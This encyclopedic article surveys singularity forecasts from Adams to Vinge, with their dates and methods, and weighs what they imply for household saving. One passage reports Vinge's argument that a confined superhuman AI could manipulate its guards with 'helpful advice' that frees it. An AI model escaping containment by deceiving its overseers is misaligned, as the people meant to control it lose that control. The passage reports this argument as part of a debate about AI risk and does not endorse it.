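# Forecasts of a technological singularity and the economic preparations people were advised to make

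## What a technological singularity is, and why it would matter to a household's finances

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence, or machine-enhanced human intelligence, changes the world too fast or too deeply for earlier expectations to hold. Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a formula stops giving sensible values, for example by becoming infinite. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where their equations fail. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied the word to technology. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity* comes from a 1983 magazine article in which Vinge compared the arrival of minds greater than ours to the inside of a black hole, because people on this side of it cannot see in.

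Forecasts of a technological singularity are older than the term, and many of them name a year. Since the 1990s, some forecasters, and some of the economists and investors who read them, have also given financial advice. Some said to buy shares, because machines would soon do the work and the income would go to the machines' owners. Others said to stop saving, because money would soon not matter. The two kinds of advice assume different ideas of what a singularity is.

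### Three meanings of the word

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating change is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the next fifty years will bring more change than the last fifty did. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict dates. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. A forecaster who believes that human-level AI (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) needs a thousand times today's computing power per dollar would therefore predict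 it in about twenty years. Human engineers could keep the curve going for a century, so the argument doesn't require machines to design other machines.

The event horizon school takes its name from the boundary around a black hole that no light can leave. Yudkowsky traced the school to Vinge, who in 1993 expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. On this view, human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter is producing it, the future will be strange in a way that new gadgets are not. The strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. The claim could be true even if technology had advanced slowly for centuries before somebody built one superhuman mind, and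 even if that mind never improved itself.

The chess example has a weakness that matters to savers. A beginner who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that Deep Blue will win, and someone deciding whether to pay into a pension mostly needs to know the outcome of a singularity rather than the steps leading to it.

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines, an argument that the statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9 others, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to ten improvements and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, then after fifty rounds every new round brings more than a hundred. Such an explosion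 could begin even in a decade when technological progress in general had been slowing down. Contrary to the event horizon school, outsiders might know a fair amount about what the machine would do if its builders had fixed its goals beforehand.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose that human-level machines design processors, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop the process short of infinity, so it would not produce a singularity in the strict mathematical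 sense, but those limits may still lie very far above human abilities.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099. A strong believer in the event horizon would consider that forecast worthless, while a strong believer in the intelligence explosion would consider it much too slow. Fox (2011) pointed out in *Planning for the End of the Era* that people who take the singularity seriously also reach opposite conclusions about investing, depending on which school they follow.

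### What a household stands to lose

To economists, a person's human capital is the present value of what they can expect to earn by working. "Present value" means that a dollar of pay due in 2050 counts for less than a dollar today. "Capital" by itself means anything that yields income without its owner's labour, such as shares, land and buildings.

For most people of working age, human capital is worth much more than savings. The CFA Institute's *Your Client's Biggest Asset Isn't in Their Portfolio* (2026), written for financial advisers, gives the example of a 30-year-old with $50,000 in savings and $2 million in discounted future earnings, which makes savings about 2% of the total. The World Bank's *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth* puts human capital at 60% of global wealth in 2020, compared with 32% for produced capital, which includes factories, roads, urban land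 and intellectual property.

Abbott and Gallipoli (2019), in *Permanent-Income Inequality*, tracked the balance between human capital and assets over an American life. They used decades of survey data to estimate what future pay is worth to the people who expect it, and discounted it because pay is uncertain and people often cannot borrow against it. By this measure, human capital peaks near age 30, at an average of just over $700,000 in 2016 dollars. As people age, they largely turn human capital into savings and other assets, which are a fairly small part of the total until about 40 and practically all of it after 70.

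Abbott and Gallipoli found that assets made up more than 60% of the combined lifetime wealth of American households in 2016, up from around 40% in the early 1990s. That total doesn't describe most households, because ownership is very uneven. The richest tenth held 77% of net worth, while the tenth with the most human capital held 40% of all human capital. Poorer households had few assets or none at any age.

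More recent figures are similar. ConsumerAffairs' *Incomes are up, but debt payments are squeezing more households* reports that the median American family had a net worth of $215,900, including the home, in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey. About 56% of families owned shares, including those in retirement accounts, and those families' median holding was $77,400, less than one year of median family income. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* reports that families headed by someone under 35 had a median net worth of $33,000.

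Nearly all of a typical young household's wealth is its future earnings, which depend on human work staying scarce and well paid. The household can't sell those future earnings, but it can save part of its pay while the pay lasts.

Saving moves spending from now to later. This benefits the saver only if they are still alive, money still buys things, and the assets still legally belong to them. Ordinary financial planning uses mortality tables to allow for death and largely assumes that money and property law will continue to work. A singularity could undermine any of these conditions. Money, for example, might lose its value either because there was nothing left to buy or because the things people want cost almost nothing.

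### Four outcomes

The financial advice comes down to weighing four outcomes.

There may be no singularity, and the economy may keep growing much as it has. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, notes that American output per head has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars, the Great Depression, electrification and the computer. At that rate it nearly doubles over a 35-year career. They also sketched a case where AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which would raise output per head by a few thousand dollars by 2050. In 2025 they thought this case more reasonable than any singularity. Saving would be as worthwhile as ever, and anyone who stopped saving at 35 because of a forecast would reach old age short of money.

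Wages may collapse while capital keeps its value. Once a machine can do a job, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than the machine costs, and the income from production goes to whoever owns the machines. Earlier saving matters most in this outcome, because a household without capital would depend on the state or on other people's generosity.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, gives the most detailed recent estimates. It models an extreme scenario for the United States in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output is then 32% higher than it would be without AI, and the share of national income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%. These figures imply that workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, while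 the owners of capital receive roughly 80% more. Wages for office and professional workers end up 11.5% below their path without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34% above it. The paper attaches no probability to the scenario, and its model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

Standard long-run models also give a reason to doubt that owners of capital would keep the gains. In these models people can always build more machines, so the return on capital gradually falls back to its usual level and the gains end up in wages. That reasoning assumes that production still needs people for something. The advice to own capital is strongest if production eventually stops needing people, or if the asset is one that nobody can easily make more of.

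Abundance may make savings unnecessary. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote in 2026 that saving for the distant future is "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance", in a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026). If Musk is right, a saver has gone without some holidays unnecessarily, which is a bearable mistake. But high output helps a household only if some of it reaches them. Gulf News' *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* gives the example of a family whose bills fall by 100 dirhams a month thanks to AI, but whose pay falls by 400 because there are fewer shifts, leaving them 300 dirhams worse off. Rent may not fall much, since robots can make buildings cheaper to put up but cannot make more land near a good school.

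A catastrophe may make savings worthless by killing the saver or by stopping banks and courts from working. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) reports that Nate Soares, president of the institute that published Yudkowsky's essay, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity above 50% and no longer pays into a retirement account. Slovenske novice's *Strokovnjak za umetno inteligenco prenehal varčevati* adds that he has paid in nothing for a decade but still has the money from an earlier job at Google. Musk takes the same view of pension contributions, although he expects the opposite future.

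Saving helps if ordinary life continues, or if wages collapse but capital keeps its value. Under abundance or catastrophe, the saver loses only the enjoyment of spending the money sooner. Someone who spends everything and then grows old in a world where savings still matter could face decades of poverty. When Annapurna (2026) asked readers of the forum LessWrong *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, one replied that even a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%.

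As a rough rule, saving a dollar is worthwhile if *p* × *R* × *m* is greater than 1, where *p* is the probability that savings will matter, *R* is the amount a saved dollar grows to after inflation, and *m* is the good an extra dollar does later divided by the good it does now. If *p* is 20% and the money doubles, *m* has to exceed 2.5. It may well do so for a person who would otherwise live on a small state pension, but probably not for a person with ample savings. Confidence in either doom or plenty is therefore a reason to save less, but a person would have to be very confident to justify saving nothing.

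A forecast of a singularity has two parts, a date and a description of what follows, and the advice depends on both. A 30-year-old who earns $60,000 a year, expects to do so until 65, and discounts future pay at 3% a year has human capital of about $1.29 million. If machines end paid work in ten years, her human capital is only about $510,000, and she has those ten years to acquire enough capital to live on. If they end it in 25 years, she loses about a fifth of the $1.29 million and has most of a career to prepare. If the singularity comes in ten years but brings abundance for everyone, she will not need the shares she cut her spending to buy. A forecaster who holds the strong event horizon claim can give her a date but no description, and so has no grounds for telling her to buy shares or to stop saving.

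## Forecasts before the idea had a popular name, 1909 to 1988

Forecasters predicted dates for something like a singularity long before Vinge named it. Between 1909 and 1988 they extrapolated from the lengths of historical eras, from world population and from the price of computers. Although these methods had little in common, several produced a date in the 2020s or 2030s.

### Adams and the law of squares

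The American historian Henry Adams finished *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* on New Year's Day 1909. He took the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. Water can be ice, liquid or steam, and passes abruptly from one to the next at a critical point. Adams supposed that human thought had phases too, and that he could work out how long each lasts.

Adams thought everyone accepted one change of phase, the shift from religion to mechanical science between 1500 and 1700. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, by which time electricity and radium had made physics unintelligible to people who had learned it a generation earlier. For the other dates he used a "law of squares", under which each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. The Religious Phase before the Mechanical Phase therefore lasted 300², or 90,000 years, and the Electric Phase after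 it would last √300, or a little over 17 years, ending in 1917. A final Ethereal Phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams also tried ending the Mechanical Phase in 2000, which makes the next two phases last 20 years and about four and a half years, and ends the series around 2025.

He was unsure what would follow. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change from water to vapour.

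Nothing that happened in 1921 matches the forecast. The arithmetic could not have worked, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so a calculation in months gives an Electric Phase of five years instead of seventeen. In centuries, the phase lasts 1.73 centuries and ends around 2073.

Adams had firmer evidence that change was speeding up. By his reckoning, the power available to society grew a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, doubling about every ten years. But growth at a steady doubling rate can continue indefinitely, so it doesn't imply a final date. Adams offered his scheme as a guess and left it to physicists to find a better formula.

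The word "singularity" entered the discussion half a century later, without any date. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they had before. Ulam's summary doesn't mention thinking machines, and Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann had been right about most of the events leading to the Second World War, but had then thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it didn't come.

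### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

A quantity that grows exponentially, say by 1% a year, is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with size, and the formula reaches infinity at a date we can calculate.

The simplest case is dx/dt = kx², where x is the size of the thing, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is then kx, so doubling the size doubles the rate. To solve the equation, look at 1/x instead of x. Its rate of change is −(1/x²) × dx/dt, which is just −k. So 1/x falls in a straight line, and at some date T it hits zero. That gives

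x = 1/(k(T − t)),

which is infinite at T. Take something that is growing at 1% a year today. If its growth is exponential, it will be about 2.7 times as large in a century. If its growth is hyperbolic, it doubles in 50 years, doubles again in the next 25 and again in the next 12.5, and by the end of the century it is infinite.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, that the human population grows faster per person as it gets larger. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the flies compete for food. But people can talk to one another and cooperate, so the three suggested that a larger population would be better at protecting and feeding itself.

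They collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ, and let the data choose the constants. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple case above. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. The team added that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

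The figure 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. A profile in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek and notes that the date was von Foerster's birthday. The team also made fun of their curve by running it backwards, which put the year with a single human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

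They were more serious about the argument over food. They reasoned that technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so their great-great-grandchildren would die of crowding rather than hunger. Under their formula, each person has only one square foot of land about an hour before the population becomes infinite.

The table compares the formula with United Nations population estimates. Its last column gives the annual growth rate that the formula requires at each date.

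| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

Population growth fell below the rate the formula required about twenty years before the population itself fell below the curve. Growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, faster than the formula required, because medicine was cutting death rates while families were still large. By 1975 the population was more than a tenth ahead of the curve. From about then growth was too slow, and the lead shrank. This lag explains why accounts of the failure disagree. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) describes the formula as on track through 1973, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026;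 Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of schedule in 1994. It fell behind within a year or two.

Von Foerster's team assumed that more people would produce better technology, which would then lead to more surviving children. That second step failed as countries grew richer and contraception became easier to get. Women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have fewer than two and a half today. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay on the formula, describes this as the cancellation of a singularity, because greater wealth no longer led to more people and therefore more inventors. He adds that AI might restart the process by turning money into researchers directly.

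The *Doomsday* paper had proposed something similar, cutting the average family to just over two children, and predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult. Most of the fall came from couples' own decisions, although China's government imposed strict limits.

The world had about 8.3 billion people when 13 November 2026 passed, a population the formula had predicted for 2004. The curve fitted about nineteen centuries of population estimates but became inaccurate within four decades of publication.

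### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good made his first dated forecast three years before his famous paper on the intelligence explosion. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one with the potential of the baby Newton only slightly more than that. Its builders could then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. Good expected science to undergo an "explosive" development at that stage, meaning one far faster than any before.

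His guess for the date, "for what it is worth", was 1978. He supported his cost estimate with figures of about ten billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex, perhaps a hundred connections on each, and electronic parts that would run a million times as fast as a neuron. He did not calculate the date from these figures. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the explosion would have to come from specially bred human geniuses, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

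The better-known version of I. J. Good's argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

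The argument rests mostly on the definition, since a machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines. But the definition doesn't explain how to build the first one, so the date needs separate support. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he still thought the machine was only "a few decades" away, and he proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

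The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by then, but it could only play chess. The miss doesn't refute a forecast whose stated probability may have been only slightly above one half, though it does count against anyone who was nearly certain. Good's 1978 guess is harder to score because he attached no probability to it.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

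Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of the theory of machine learning, wrote equations for the kind of runaway Good had described. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) set out a series of milestones. Researchers would first find a general theory of problem solving. He thought this would most likely take two to 25 years, but could take anywhere from one to 50. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow five or ten years later, and a machine with roughly human ability in mathematics, science and industry a few years after that. About ten years later, there would be ten thousand such machines, enough to match all the world's creative computer scientists.

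The cost of computing was halving every four years. Solomonoff assumed that doubling the number of computer scientists, counting artificial ones, would shorten the halving time to two years. As computing got cheaper, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make the cost fall even faster, setting off an intelligence explosion.

Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be annual spending on AI computers. Solomonoff's two equations are

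dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

In the first, the community grows by however much computing the budget buys. In the second, the percentage improvement in computing is proportional to the size of the community. Setting A = 0.1733 gives a doubling every four years while c stays at 1. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, as in von Foerster's formula, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive budget. At R = 1, which buys the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices, c reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, a delay of only 17 years.

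To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. If that price halved ten times over 40 years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025. With spending of $10 million a year, the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, in 2036. Solomonoff expected the equations to break down before reaching infinity, but he thought the community could still grow at least a hundredfold, enough to make a century's worth of discoveries in a year.

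The date is still ten years away, and changing the cost estimate moves it surprisingly little. In an afterthought, Solomonoff said his figure for one brain might be too low by a factor of three to ten, which would delay the date by six to 13 years at his rate of progress. He also thought he had overestimated the hardware needed to match the scientific community, which would make the date earlier.

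The second equation matters much more. It holds only if a researcher can always improve computing by the same percentage, however good it already is. If each researcher instead adds a fixed amount of computing power per dollar each year, so that dx/dt = Ac, then c and x both grow exponentially and there is no infinity point. Solomonoff knew that the price trend had depended on radically new inventions, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He wrote that for inventions we cannot yet foresee, we have only "a faith based on performance of the past".

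### How Moravec measured the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a firmer basis for estimating the cost of hardware equivalent to a brain. His book *Mind Children* came out in 1988, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) summarised the calculation.

He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood it well and had written computer programs that did similar work. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre carries about ten results a second, each describing a feature of a small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. A computer vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. So the retina does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second.

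Moravec then scaled his estimate up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons but 100,000 times the volume. He chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. That was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, and about a million times that of a desktop computer.

Finally, he plotted the price of calculation since 1900 and found that it had fallen about a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years. A personal computer needed a millionfold improvement, which would take forty years, until about 2030.

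As with Solomonoff's method, large errors change the forecast little. If Moravec had scaled by neurons or by volume instead of choosing a figure between the two, his estimate of the brain's power would have changed tenfold and his date by less than seven years. Only a very large error would make the forecast badly wrong. Vinge reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute so much that existing hardware might be ten billion times too weak. At Moravec's rate, that gap would take 67 years to close.

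In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate of the computing power needed to 100 trillion instructions per second. He now scaled from the retina to the brain by volume alone, because the brain's neurons are larger. As a check, he rated Deep Blue's chess hardware at about a thirtieth of that figure and suggested that Kasparov might plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth. This is weak support, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The new estimate was ten times the old one, but computer performance was now doubling every year instead of every two, so Moravec still expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

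His earlier dates had moved much more. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that in 1974 he had estimated the brain's computing power at one trillion operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach it in ten years. By the end of the 1970s he hoped that an effort like that of the weapons laboratories would produce a supercomputer in about 20 years. Neither project happened, and in the 1980s he began waiting for ordinary machines to become cheap instead.

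Moravec's supercomputer forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Several machines had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. None of them thought like a person, which Moravec attributed to AI researchers' lack of access to such machines. In a 1998 paper, he had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one human being when there were millions of inexpensive originals. But he also noted in that paper that a program trained once on a big computer can be copied to any number of others, which is a good reason to do it.

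Moravec's former adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had argued in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. He said it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was even partly right, a hardware forecast gives only the earliest plausible date for human-level AI. Moravec did expect software to take work. He wanted robots to acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals had evolved them. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that the first real rivals to human intelligence would arrive in 2050, decades after he expected the hardware to be cheap. Vinge relied on Moravec's hardware projections and Good's idea of runaway machine intelligence for his 1993 forecast.

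### What they said about money

None of these forecasters seems to have told individual readers what to do with their savings, though some of the dates fell well within a working life. Someone who was 30 when Good published his 1965 paper turned 65 in 2000, so by his estimate an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before she retired.

When these forecasters discussed income at all, they were thinking about government policy. Von Foerster's team mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In 1962 Good expected efficient robots to cause unemployment, and hoped the machines would suggest economic policies to deal with it. In the next chapter of the same book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed generously because, he argued, being unemployed is harder than most jobs. If the pay were high enough, he wrote, people would give up half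 of it to have a job.

Moravec (1994) came closest to the later advice to own capital. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he predicted that robots would take over farming and manufacturing while most people made a living by providing services to one another. Those services depend on customers who earn money in those two industries. As robots replaced these workers, money would accumulate with the owners of the robot companies and become scarce for everyone else.

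Moravec thought that a majority with votes and free time would refuse to live under a minority of "non-working hereditary capitalists". Governments would tax the robot companies and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until it approached birth. He also expected ordinary manufactured goods to become too cheap to be very profitable, and taxes to become the companies' largest expense. Under this forecast, people who bought shares in robot companies would do well at first, but anyone counting on the profits for life would have to share them with everybody else.

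## Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vernor Vinge was a science fiction writer who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University. In an interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, he wrote that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own. He said this prospect already haunted some science fiction writers because it ruled out realistic stories about an interstellar future. According to Vinge, a writer who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough that the world stayed intelligible.

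Ten years later, in a paper for a March 1993 symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Without it, he expected better technology to produce only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he would not have counted as a singularity.

### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain.

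Vinge also took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, which is only partly right. If each of the four routes had a 30% chance of working and they were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 76%. If all four succeeded or failed together, it would still be 30%. Vinge wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and a note in a later reprint of his paper adds that the biological route also depends on it indirectly.

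Vinge thought it would probably be much easier to amplify human intelligence than to build a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing people. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams made up of people and computers enter chess tournaments. He also thought the Internet might bring about a singularity before anything else did.

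Vinge based his dates largely on the trend in computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines had accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range, 2005 to 2030, was almost the same. But he also expected the software to take "lots of false starts", so that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. That should have made his range for machine intelligence noticeably later than the range for hardware. The routes that use existing human minds might explain why it wasn't, though Vinge didn't estimate how long any single route would take.

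### Two statements about timing

In the paper's abstract, Vinge predicts that "within thirty years" people will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Counted from the symposium, the thirty years end in March 2023.

In the second statement, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years to avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years.

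The two predictions differ because the means to create superhuman intelligence could exist for years before anyone used them. The first prediction could therefore come true in 2023 without any superhuman intelligence existing. It is also hard to check, since it is difficult to tell whether a machine that nobody built was possible. The second is easier to score, although Vinge gave no probability, and "surprised" could mean a chance of one in five or one in fifty.

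Vinge didn't consistently distinguish between having the means to create superhuman intelligence and actually creating it. In the body of the paper, he wrote that its creation would come within thirty years. He also wished he were looking at these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". A 1996 essay that he attached to his later replies to critics predicted that computers would probably reach superhuman power "within the next thirty years". This moved the deadline from 2023 to 2026, the kind of shift Platt had complained about.

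### Runaway progress

Vinge's argument for runaway progress starts from evolution. Animals mostly adapt by natural selection, which tests each change by whether the animal lives or dies. People can imagine the result of an action before they try it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, perhaps by as much. They would also create more intelligent successors, each in less time than the last. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen in the next century.

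Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-level mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which is qualitatively better than a human one. He doubted that a dog's mind running at high speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of thinking. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence was wrongly based on the weak kind.

The comparison with evolution makes a speed-up plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait for an experiment to finish or for concrete to set. Faster thinking would therefore speed up a technology's development less when thinking is a smaller part of the work.

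Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the singularity. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned the work would only ensure that somebody else did it first. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied by imagining a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. The prisoner would have almost two years to plan during each minute of the guards' time, and could eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought fixed rules of behaviour would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and competitors would build the more dangerous version.

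Competition is a reason to think that people will build superhuman intelligence if they can. It adds little to the case that they will do so by 2030, since people can compete without knowing how to write the software.

### What should come first

Vinge named several symptoms of an approaching singularity. The most important for a household was that automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs". Programs for algebra and computer-aided design had already taken over much low-level drudgery, and he thought an ever smaller elite did the truly productive work. He expected the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" to finally come true.

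In 1998 Vinge made this symptom easier to test by specifying that the unemployment would have to persist and that "job slots moving to new sectors" would not count. If software replaces insurance clerks and they become nurses after a few difficult years, the symptom hasn't appeared.

He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he began writing, a radical idea took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He expected other artists to start having the same trouble imagining the future as science fiction writers. In 1998 he added a symptom from engineering. Programmers would stop specifying everything a large system does and adopt unpredictable, biological methods. He thought that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals.

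The final step might still surprise everyone, including the researchers who took it.

Vinge also described what he would expect to see if his forecast was wrong. In the early 2000s, hardware performance would begin to level off because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever become aware. This might happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines cannot think as people do.

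By 1998 Vinge considered software the most likely obstacle. He offered a mock law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would double what software could do, and the next doubling would require a trillion. He did not claim that the law was true, and he had no measure of how effective software is. If the law held, the singularity would never come, even if hardware improved exactly as forecast.

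### Survival without financial advice

Vinge's 1993 paper is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, but it contains no financial advice. Vinge was worried about the survival of humanity. He hoped that even small human actions could influence how the singularity began. Most of his practical suggestions were research projects on connecting people with computers.

The event horizon makes it hard to go further, because anyone who recommends shares for the long term has to assume that companies will still pay their profits to human shareholders. Vinge would not assume that. When he discussed technological unemployment in 1998, he wrote that arguments about economic return would have to consider "just who (or what)" was receiving it. If the machines kept the returns, human shareholders might be no better off than people who depended on wages.

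The symptoms Vinge described would appear before the singularity, when money and property would presumably still have value. A reader who was 30 in 1993 would be 42 in 2005 and 67 in 2030, so the forecast covered the second half of her career, and her job might disappear before the singularity arrived. That gave her a reason to save while she was still earning, even if she couldn't guess what would come afterwards, though Vinge did not draw this conclusion himself.

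In 1994, a writer in *Science Fiction Eye*, also quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, made fun of enthusiasts who thought it pointless to work in "doomed" industries such as microelectronics and genetic engineering. Anyone who left microelectronics for that reason gave up well-paid work in a field the forecast depended on.

### Hanson asks for a specific claim

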